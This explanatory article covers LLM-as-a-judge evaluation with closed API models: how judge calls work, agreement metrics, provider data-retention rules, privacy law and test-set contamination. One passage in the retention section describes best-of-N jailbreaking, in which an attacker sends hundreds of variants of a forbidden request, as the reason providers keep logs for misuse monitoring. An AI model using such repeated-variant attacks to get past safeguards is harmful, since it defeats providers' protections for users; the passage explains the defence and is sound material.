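# Closed API models as judges of other models' outputs: data privacy, cost and the alternatives

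## How one model grades another, and why the grader is often a closed model

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, one large language model grades the output of another. A developer who wants to know whether a new chatbot serves customers better than the old one collects answers from both and sends them to a judge model with grading instructions. The judge returns scores or preferences, and the developer uses their average in place of human ratings. The judge is very often a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The maker of a closed model does not release its weights (the numbers produced by training) and lets others use the model only through an API, an interface that lets a program send text to the company's servers and get text back. Each grading call therefore sends the material to an outside company, which charges by the token, a unit of text that is often only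 part of a word.

If a question is multiple choice, or a sum with one result, a short program can grade the answer by comparing it with a key. This doesn't work for open questions, because two good answers to "why did the firm's profits fall?" may have hardly a phrase in common, while a wrong one can repeat the reference answer almost word for word but leave out a "not". The older automatic metrics, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) warns that this penalises valid paraphrases when there is only one reference. People can grade paraphrases well, but they are slow and expensive. A judge model also grades by meaning, more or less, and is much faster.

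### One judge call, part by part

In a judge call, the evaluation program fills in a template, sends it as a single request, and reads the reply. Here is an invented example from a shop testing a support chatbot.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| User's prompt | I bought headphones 20 days ago and opened the box. Can I send them back? |
| Answer under test | Yes. You have 30 days to return any item for a full refund. |
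| Reference answer (optional) | The shop takes back unopened items within 30 days. It takes back opened headphones only if they are faulty. |
| Rubric | Pass the answer if it gives the right policy for this customer's case. Otherwise fail it. Ignore tone and length. |
| Format instruction | Explain in two sentences, then write PASS or FAIL. |
| *Reply:* explanation | The answer applies the 30-day rule to opened headphones. The reference allows that return only for a fault, and the customer mentions none. |
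| *Reply:* verdict | FAIL |

The judge needs the user's prompt because an answer is good or bad only in relation to a request. In a longer chat, it also needs the earlier turns. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) first split two-turn conversations into separate prompts, but the judge had trouble locating the assistant's previous reply. They then put the whole conversation into one prompt, which works better but sends more text to the judge.

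A reference answer matters most when the judge may not have the correct answer itself. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 gradings. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6. They fell to 3 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call and pasted that solution into the grading prompt as a reference. GPT-4 could often solve a problem on its own but still grade it incorrectly when the prompt contained someone else's wrong solution.

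The rubric is the written standard, and rubrics vary widely in detail. The MT-Bench prompt contains only a list of qualities to consider, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and an instruction to give a mark from 1 to 10. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), a test of long professional documents, uses far more detailed checklists developed with specialists, averaging 41 items for one legal task. GPT-4o checks, item by item, whether the information in the expert's reference also appears in the model's document. One of the legal rubrics took more than ten hours of expert work to write.

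A person can check the explanation when a verdict looks odd. The verdict has a fixed format so that the program can find it, though the program occasionally fails to. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, GPT-5.5 returned a usable judgment for 99.5% of 21,600 responses and Claude Opus 4.7 for 95.5%.

With a closed judge, everything in the table above the reply goes to the provider. In a real evaluation, the user's prompt may be a customer's message, and the answer may come from an unreleased model.

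### Direct scoring and pairwise comparison

The headphones example uses direct scoring, in which the judge receives one answer and gives it a score or a pass/fail grade. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Direct scoring costs less when there are many models to rank, because it takes fewer calls. Ranking ten models on 80 questions takes 800 direct scores, while comparing all 45 pairs of models takes 3,600 calls. An evaluator can avoid that growth by comparing every model with one fixed opponent. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 chose between a new model's answers to 805 questions and those of OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. Pairwise comparison works better when two answers are close in quality,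 since a judge scoring them separately may well give both the same score. Zheng and colleagues also expected direct scores to change more than pairwise preferences if the evaluator changes the judge model.

Pairwise judges are prone to position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second). When Zheng and colleagues gave judges two very similar answers and then reversed the order, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in only 24%. They proposed asking twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if the same answer won both times. This doubles the bill, since the 3,600 calls become 7,200. The bias has shrunk in many newer models, but not all. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5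 Pro and 0.192 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B.

### Measuring whether a judge is right

To check a judge, researchers have people label a sample of the same answers. The simplest measure is raw agreement, also called accuracy against human labels: the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict. It can flatter a judge badly when most answers pass. Suppose humans pass 90 answers out of 100, and the judge's verdicts on the same 100 come out like this:

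| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 87 | 3 |
| Human fails | 8 | 2 |

The judge passed eight of the ten bad answers. Its 89% agreement is lower than the 90% a program would score by passing every answer.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two graders passed answers at random, each at their usual rate. The humans pass 90% and the judge 95%, so by chance they would both pass an answer 85.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.95) and both fail it 0.5% of the time (0.10 × 0.05). That makes pₑ 0.86, and kappa is 0.03 / 0.14, or about 0.21. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the program that always prints "pass" gets 0. If the humans and the judge had each passed half the answers, the same 89% agreement would have given a kappa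 of 0.78.

In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models agreed at a high rate on one yes-or-no label, but only because nearly every label was "no". Kappa showed that they did not agree on which items should get a "yes".

Kappa is also flawed, because it can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if the judge handles that class well (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025, *Balanced Accuracy*). Take a judge that recognises 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones. Its kappa is 0.80 on an evenly split set, but about 0.24 on a set where only 2% of answers are bad, because its few false alarms outnumber the real failures. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two recognition rates, is 90% in both cases. For the judge in the table it is 58%, barely above the 50% that a program would score by passing every answer. To interpret a single agreement figure,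 a reader needs to know at least how many of the answers failed.

Exact agreement is too strict a test for scores on a scale, so researchers use correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the judge's scores and the human scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares their rank orders. Neither is affected by a constant offset, so a judge that added 20 points to every human score would still have a perfect correlation. Mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, does reflect the offset.

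*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared the marks that nine people and two small judge models gave to 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The people agreed closely with one another. One of the judges, Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, gave an identical mark on all three repeats for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.275 with the average human mark. They differed from that mark by 27.7 points on average and were usually too high. The answers came from GPT-2, a very small and old type of model, so the correlations are a poor guide to other settings, but the experiment shows that a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still disagree with people.

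### How GPT-4 became the usual judge

Yang and colleagues reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences and found that fewer than 1% of those published before 2023 used language models as judges. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the model's judgments against people's.

The turning point was a study by Zheng and colleagues in June 2023. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two models' answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4 also did much better than the other judges in the study. When the researchers padded answers with a reworded copy of their own lists, the padding misled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%.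 These results were a good reason to pay for a closed judge in 2023. Others soon treated GPT-4's verdicts as a standard, and *JudgeLM* (2023) trained smaller judges on them.

The well-known 85% agreement between GPT-4 and humans excludes ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. If chance agreement among three outcomes is one third, 66% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49. Three years later, Norman and colleagues found a similar kappa of 0.45 for GPT-4o on MT-Bench, where its raw agreement was 83%. They attribute the whole difference between those two figures to chance, but even a chance rate of one half would give a kappa of 0.66. Much of the gap probably arises because the raw figure excludes ties. On JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct, GPT-4o's raw agreement was 66.7% and its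 kappa 0.31, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95.6% and 0.88.

OpenAI's early lead has lasted in some fields. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies and found that 67% used OpenAI judges, with GPT-4o the most common single model. A second review, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar et al., 2026), found that 27 of 49 studies used only GPT-family judges.

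Elsewhere the choice of judge in 2026 is wider, and researchers often pair judges from rival companies so that no model is the only judge of models from its own company. *SciIntBench* used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each of which agreed with the human majority about 91% of the time, with a kappa near 0.86. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) paired GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3.1 and kept the lower of their two scores. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, used the cheaper closed models GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash.

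An open model can now be a more accurate judge than a closed one. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when not to act, compared three judges with human labels on 277 responses. GPT-5.4, a closed model, matched the human majority in 97.1% of cases. GLM-5, whose weights anyone can download, matched it in 94.2%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, also closed, in 87.7%.

### Closed, open-weight and local

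GLM-5 is an open-weight model, which means its maker publishes the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. An open-weight judge is local only if it runs on machines the evaluating organisation controls, and many researchers use open-weight models through somebody else's servers. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro as a judge alongside GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and sent the requests for all three through one outside service, OpenRouter.

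*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested GPT-5 and three other closed models through their makers' APIs. It also used APIs for two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 from DeepSeek and a 70-billion-parameter Llama hosted by Together AI. Only Qwen-2.5-7B ran locally, on a single graphics card. Using an open-weight model on a hosted service sends data to an outside company, just as using a closed model does, but the user can move the same weights to another host or in-house.

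Researchers make three complaints about closed judges. First, using one means sending data to an outside company. Huang and colleagues raise this as a privacy risk, and hospitals may not be allowed to send patient records. Second, the cost rises with every answer graded. *Medmarks* replaced GPT-4.1, the usual judge for one of its benchmarks, with GPT-5 mini because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive. Third, the judge can change. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) excludes all closed judges, chiefly because companies update and withdraw hosted models, so nobody can reproduce today's scores later.

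## What a provider keeps when evaluation data reaches its servers

How much the first of these complaints matters depends on what the evaluator sends. Suppose a hospital is testing a chatbot for recently discharged patients and uses a closed model as the judge. A patient has written: "I'm 71 and you did my hip on 3 November. I take warfarin. Is ibuprofen all right for the pain?" The chatbot replied that ibuprofen is fine with food, which is dangerous because taking it with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. The grading program sends the judge the question, the answer and the chatbot's system prompt (the hospital's standing instructions), so that the answer can be judged against what the chatbot was supposed to do. It also sends a rubric in which the hospital's pharmacists have listed the drug combinations that an answer must warn about.

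The provider now has the patient's message, the system prompt, the rubric, the model's answer and the judge's reply. The patient gave no name, but anyone with the hospital's surgery list could identify them from the age, operation, date and drug in the message. The system prompt may contain internal phone numbers and rules for when to call a doctor. The rubric took specialists days to write, and the answer comes from an unreleased model. One answer reveals little, but 2,000 graded answers would show a competitor where the model fails. The judge's reply is also sensitive, because a good explanation repeats the facts of the case.

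The provider could then train a later model on the text, which is also one way for a secret test set to leak. It could also store the text or let its staff read it. The text could even reach outsiders, through a court order or theft. Staff review, court orders and theft mostly depend on storage, because once the provider deletes the text, nobody can read or steal it. Training is the easiest of these risks to rule out, but a promise not to train doesn't limit the others, so it isn't enough for a buyer to ask only whether the provider trains on its data.

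### OpenAI's rules in November 2026

OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API since 1 March 2023, unless the customer opts in, but it does store the data. Its abuse-monitoring logs, which it uses to enforce its usage policies, can hold prompts and responses for up to 30 days. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it is reasonably necessary to protect OpenAI's services or other people. Some API features also store data they need later, such as an uploaded file, which OpenAI calls application state.

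A customer can apply for zero data retention (ZDR), under which OpenAI leaves prompts and responses out of its abuse logs. OpenAI must approve each customer, and the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow the rules. Whether ZDR covers a judge call depends on the endpoint, the API address for one kind of request.

| Endpoint | What an evaluator might use it for | Storage apart from the abuse logs | ZDR available |
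|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions | Single grading calls | None, with small exceptions | Yes |
| Responses | Single grading calls | At least 30 days by default, none under ZDR | Yes |
| Batches | Thousands of gradings in one job | Until the customer deletes it | No |
| Evals | Running tests with OpenAI's own tools | Until the customer deletes it | No |
| Files | Uploading the answers to grade | Until the customer deletes it | No |
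| Fine-tuning | Training a judge on OpenAI's servers | Until the customer deletes it | No |

The endpoints best suited to a large evaluation don't support zero data retention (ZDR). If a hospital with ZDR moves its grading from single calls to cheaper batches, its text still stays out of the abuse logs, but OpenAI stores the batch until someone deletes it. An administrator can also switch ZDR off for one project while the rest of the organisation keeps it, so the evaluation team needs to check the setting for the project it uses.

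Even on the eligible endpoints, OpenAI may keep an encrypted form of the model's intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours to avoid reprocessing the same opening text. Judge calls are well suited to this caching because they tend to begin with the same instructions and rubric. OpenAI also scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review, whatever the customer's setting.

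OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers, after telling them in writing, so two hospitals that use the same judge may be under different terms. *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) lists this right first among the caveats to OpenAI's guarantees. OpenAI has two replacement settings. Under Private Retention, it keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person may review it unless the law requires that. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers (programs that automatically sort text, here into harmful and harmless) mark as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. OpenAI limits Safety Retention to cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

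### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic has a similar arrangement, which it now calls Legacy ZDR. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company stores no prompts or responses after returning the reply, unless the law requires it or an automated safety system flags the session. It may keep flagged text for up to two years. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for every ZDR customer. Like OpenAI's arrangement, Legacy ZDR does not cover batches or uploaded files, but the API still accepts them from ZDR customers. Anthropic stores batches for 29 days.

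Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about how long it keeps data from customers without any special arrangement. It states that Anthropic does not retain conversations by default, except for certain models. But in the Console, the website where customers manage their accounts, the "standard" option is 30-day retention. A customer without zero data retention (ZDR) should assume 30 days unless its contract gives another figure.

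On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models. That day it released Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, to everyone. Under the policy in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic keeps all of these models' prompts and outputs for 30 days, on every platform that offers the models.

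Anthropic's reason for keeping data is that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A classifier that processes each version separately and keeps no record of it cannot detect the series. Spying and extortion campaigns can also consist of steps that look innocent individually.

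Detecting misuse is a good reason for a provider to keep some data, but an automated monitor could mistake the grading of a safety test for an attack. Such a test often consists of hundreds of variants of a harmful request, and a judge prompt contains the request together with the tested model's answer. It is unclear how often monitors make this mistake. A team that grades answers about weapons or hacking would be wise to plan for the two-year limit on flagged text rather than the 30-day limit.

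Anthropic has also loosened its description of when employees may read the stored text. In June, it promised that employees could see a conversation only if a system had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing, and that their tools would prevent copying and export. The later version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, gives a flag for "potential harm" as an example of when review can happen, and omits the sentence about copying. In both versions, Anthropic promises that only a small group of approved reviewers can get access, and that they cannot alter the log of what they open.

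Customers objected quickly. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated and allowed no opt-out. A company could avoid it only by staying on other Claude models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* says these objections led Anthropic to change course.

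### Monitoring without a copy at the provider

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The content of a customer's requests stays in storage that the customer sets up and controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests together to find patterns that checking single requests would miss. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can look up the conversations in its own records and show them to OpenAI if it wants to appeal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two competitors' approaches in its headline.

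A day later, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote that his company had been working with more than 100 customers on much the same idea, as The Stack reported. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models with data retention. A business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and rewrite contracts. Many firms also have to follow rules about who may see legal or medical material, so they wanted their own staff to do any human review.

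EFS has three optional parts, each off until the customer turns it on: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption keys that the customer manages, and review by automated systems alone. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage and data transfer. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

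The public beta of Anthropic's misuse monitoring opened to eligible customers on 23 November. When the monitoring finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The customer's security team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

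Customers who use EFS for zero retention can't submit new jobs to the Batch API. If they also manage their own encryption keys, they can't use structured outputs on the models under the 30-day rule. Structured outputs force replies into a fixed format, and without them a grading program may miss more of the judge's verdicts.

### Which models and platforms the rule covers now

The 30-day retention rule is still the default, and EFS is an exception for eligible organisations, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the rule: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 since June, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 since 31 August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since 9 November. The temporary offer of ordinary ZDR now extends to Fable 5.2, but only for a customer's internal business applications,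 and Anthropic may withdraw it.

Claude Opus 4.7, one of the two judges in *SciIntBench*, is not on the list, so a hospital with Legacy ZDR can keep using it on the old terms. A hospital that wants Fable 5.2 for a few hard cases can turn on 30-day retention in one workspace, a separate compartment of its account, and leave ZDR in place everywhere else. It should then keep its ordinary grading out of that workspace.

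Many organisations use Claude through a cloud company, and the arrangements differ. In the table, "processor" means the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf.

| Route to Claude | Processor | 30-day copy for covered models | EFS in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic handles it | Beta |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic handles it | Beta |
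| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Stays with Amazon | Beta, run by Amazon |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Stays with Google | Beta, run by Google |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Same policy as Anthropic's own API | Beta |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Customer sets retention for each Azure subscription | Not yet |

Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS both carry Amazon's name, but Amazon is the data processor only on Bedrock. A hospital that already has a contract with Amazon for patient data might easily choose Claude Platform on AWS without noticing that the data goes to Anthropic.

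Descriptions of where the Bedrock copy is stored have also changed. The June policy placed it in "your AWS environment", which sounds like the customer's own account. The later version has only "AWS", and Anthropic's developer documentation places the copy in the cloud provider's environment. For a Bedrock customer without EFS, the safer assumption is that the copy is in Amazon's environment. Anthropic's September announcement listed Foundry among the supported platforms, but Pogorelec reported in November that support was still to come.

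### What the law requires

The hospital has legal duties beyond the provider's terms. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the hospital is the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the company that runs the judge is normally its processor. Article 28 requires a contract between them. The processor may use the data only on the hospital's documented instructions, must delete or return it when the service ends, and may bring in other companies, called sub-processors, only with the hospital's authorisation. The hospital therefore has to check the provider's list of sub-processors. OpenAI's list includes affiliated companies that provide technical and operational support.

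Safety retention does not fit this scheme well. If a processor decides why to use personal data, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use, and it needs its own legal basis. A provider that keeps patients' messages to police misuse of its models comes at least close to doing this. It could argue that secure operation is part of the service the hospital ordered. The hospital's lawyers should settle the point in the contract before the first call to the judge model.

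The GDPR regulates transfers out of Europe separately. To send patients' data to an American company, the hospital usually relies on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, if the company has joined it, or on standard contract clauses from the European Commission. Processing the data in Europe removes part of the problem. OpenAI can store and process content there, but only for customers with ZDR or another approved retention setting, and it adds a surcharge for newer models. In seven other places, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, OpenAI stores content locally but may process it elsewhere, so a British hospital can't assume its data will stay in the country just because the United Kingdom is on the list of regions.

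In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) treats a company that handles identifiable patient data for a hospital as a business associate. The hospital needs a business associate agreement (BAA) with the company before it sends that data. Neither zero data retention (ZDR) nor encryption replaces a BAA. Under 2016 guidance from the US health department, a cloud company that stores only encrypted records, without the key, is still a business associate.

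A provider may still keep data under a BAA. With Anthropic's HIPAA-ready service, for example, the company may retain patient data but must protect it with encryption, access controls and audit logs. The API enforces the service's limits more strictly than under ZDR, returning an error if a hospital tries to submit a batch or upload a file. The BAA does not cover the Console, so it does not protect a transcript that a researcher pastes into the test page there to see why the judge failed it.

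Structured outputs carry another privacy risk, because the evaluator must supply a schema describing the fields that the reply must contain. Anthropic stores schemas separately for up to 24 hours, without the protection it gives prompts. OpenAI counts them as system data, which its regional storage promise does not cover. A schema with a field called "verdict" is harmless, but patient details are at risk if someone builds a separate schema for each case and puts those details in the field names or permitted values.

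HIPAA no longer applies once the hospital has properly de-identified the data. The simplest method is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including any date relating to the patient that is more precise than a year. In the example, the hospital would have to remove "3 November" but could keep "71". Automatic redaction can do some of this work, but it misses some identifiers.

Researchers who use other people's medical data may face even stricter terms. MIMIC is a large collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, and many medical AI tests draw on it. Because the records are de-identified, HIPAA does not require a BAA. But each user signs a data use agreement with PhysioNet, the platform that distributes MIMIC, and promises not to share access with anyone else. In April 2023, PhysioNet told users that this rules out sending the data to third parties through services such as OpenAI's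 API or ChatGPT. It suggested cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, with human review switched off, and Amazon Bedrock instead. A researcher who wants a closed judge for answers about MIMIC patients has to check PhysioNet's current guidance for the exact service, since neither a ZDR agreement nor a BAA overrides the promise to PhysioNet. The same applies to an open-weight judge on somebody else's server, but not to one run locally.

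### The 2025 preservation order

A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but district judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

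According to OpenAI, the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a ZDR agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers who used ZDR endpoints. If the hospital had been an ordinary API customer that summer, its judge calls would have stayed on OpenAI's servers well past the usual 30 days, and the hospital could not have prevented this. If it had used ZDR and sent single calls instead of batches, OpenAI would have had no logs to preserve.

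The parties later agreed to end the arrangement, and Wang approved their agreement on 9 October 2025. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs had ended on 26 September, but it still held the logs it had already saved and had to keep preserving data from certain accounts selected by the Times. In a separate dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Those conversations came from consumer accounts and included no API traffic.

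No court is known to have given the Times a business customer's judge calls. The order still matters to evaluators because it suddenly replaced a 30-day retention limit with indefinite retention for customers who had no part in the lawsuit. A contract cannot prevent this, and OpenAI's current terms explicitly allow longer retention where the law requires it.

### What ZDR protects, and what customers take on trust

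The providers can fairly reply that ZDR passed this test. A company that never stored a record cannot lose it in a later breach or hand it over to a court, and its staff cannot read it later. For a hospital with a BAA and ZDR that sends single calls to an eligible model, the remaining exposure is small and consists of the seconds of processing, a short-lived cache, and whatever the safety systems flag.

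Customer-held storage (EFS) protects data somewhat less than Legacy ZDR. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the new safeguards can be equivalent to zero retention, and that may be true for Anthropic's own servers. But EFS creates a lasting copy in the hospital's cloud account, while under Legacy ZDR the provider's service creates none anywhere. A court can order the hospital to produce that copy, and a thief can try to steal it. The hospital presumably keeps the original conversations anyway, so storing the patients' messages again adds little risk. The rubric, the judge's explanations and the unreleased model's answers, though, may be in the account only because of EFS.

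The hospital also takes on work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a regulated firm now has to staff the queue of alerts itself. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says of OpenAI's system that zero retention only moves the burden of investigation to the customer, in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Unlike a large bank, a university group that grades 5,000 answers twice a year probably doesn't have a security team for this.

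Gogia considers the design entirely feasible but hard to verify. The judge model has to work on readable text, so the provider's machines must decrypt each request, however well the customer guards its keys (secure hardware can reduce this exposure). The customer then relies on the provider to discard the text afterwards and to let only automated systems read what is in the customer's storage. Auditors can examine the provider's procedures, and Anthropic offers eligible customers logs of staff access. These checks help, and a company that broke such promises to banks and hospitals would face serious consequences. Still, a customer cannot inspect the provider's servers to confirm that a particular prompt has been deleted.

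Retention terms can change. In June 2026, companies with signed zero-retention agreements learned that the agreements did not cover the newest Claude models. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a model for a given customer after written notice, and Anthropic can add models to its covered list. A hospital that plans to grade its chatbot every month for three years should recheck the retention terms each time it changes the judge.

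## Test sets that leak and judges that change

A test set with no patient data still needs protection, because a benchmark works only if the models haven't seen the answers. Suppose a team writes 500 hard questions about drug interactions, each with an expert's answer. If these enter a later model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model can score well by recalling the answers, and its score no longer shows how it would handle a new question.

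Experiments confirm that models score higher on a test when their training data includes material from it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which researchers trained the small model GPT-2 from scratch on its ordinary data, on that data plus the questions from four tests, and on that data plus both the questions and the answers. Contaminated training raised the scores on all four tests. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a critique of research on language models in computer security, reports a similar experiment that added between 20% and 100% of a test set to a model's training data. Even a partial leak raised scores significantly.

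### What a judge call gives away

In an ordinary test call, the provider sees the question, perhaps some instructions, and its own model's answer, which may be wrong. A judge call often also contains the reference answer, as in the headphones example, or a rubric that states what a correct answer must include.

Using a closed judge can also expose a test to a provider that would otherwise never see it. A team comparing three open-weight models on its own machines could keep a 500-question test in-house. If it uses a closed judge, it sends each question to the judge's provider three times, once with each model's answer.

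In *ExpertLongBench*, Ruan and colleagues keep the data for four of the 11 tasks private. One of these tasks is drafting the statement of facts for a legal case, and its expert-written references average more than 5,000 tokens. To build the checklists for most tasks, the researchers had GPT-4o extract the relevant facts from the references, and GPT-4o saw those facts again whenever it graded a model. OpenAI has received even the private references, presumably through its API and so under a promise not to train on them.

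Some benchmark hosts publish their questions but keep the answers secret and grade all submissions themselves. If such a host grades with a closed judge and a reference answer, it sends the secret answers to the judge's provider.

### How much test data researchers gave ChatGPT

*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová et al., 2024), the best-known count of such leaks, searched for papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between late November 2022 and early October 2023. It found 255 papers, of which 212 were relevant. Of those, 90 (about 42%) had used ChatGPT's web interface. These 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, and more than half of the datasets leaked almost completely.

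Balloccu and colleagues counted a paper as a leak only if it used the ChatGPT website, either directly or through unofficial programs that sent questions to it automatically. They excluded papers that used the API because OpenAI's no-training policy covered it but not the website. Website users could opt out of training, but there was no sign that any of the researchers in the counted papers had.

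The 4.7 million figure covers data that OpenAI could have trained on, but only OpenAI knows what it did train on. The estimate may be too high in places, because the survey assumed that a paper had used a whole dataset unless the paper mentioned a sample. It also misses unpublished experiments and data sent through the API before the no-training policy began.

The 42% figure is a poor guide to how often calls to judge models leak test data today. Most of the papers that leaked data appeared before OpenAI opened an API for ChatGPT in March 2023, and grading programs now normally use an API. Most also tested ChatGPT rather than using it as a judge, but several had it grade answers against references or included solved examples in their prompts. Balloccu and colleagues call this the "worst possible case" of leaking because it gives the model the desired output.

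### Whether leaked questions reach training data

Some early evidence suggests that providers of closed models train on test questions sent to them. Ravaut and colleagues report that the January 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 12.5 points higher on a 2016 language test than the version from two months earlier. Other researchers had run the test on ChatGPT in the meantime, so OpenAI may have trained on the questions they sent. It may also have improved the model in other ways.

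Newer evidence shows that test questions get into training data, but not how they get there. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked whether four publicly available base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) could recite items from 20 benchmarks. Given one problem from the programming test HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then continued with the next problems in the test, in order. HumanEval has been on the web for years, so a developer could have collected it there without using anyone's API calls.

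None of these studies traces a test item from an API call into a model's training data. A provider that trained on such calls would break its promise to paying customers, and it would gain little from 500 questions. Still, this lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training data. Some closed models also have filters that stop them from repeating training text word for word, so tests that look for such repetition don't work on them.

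### Keeping test questions out of training

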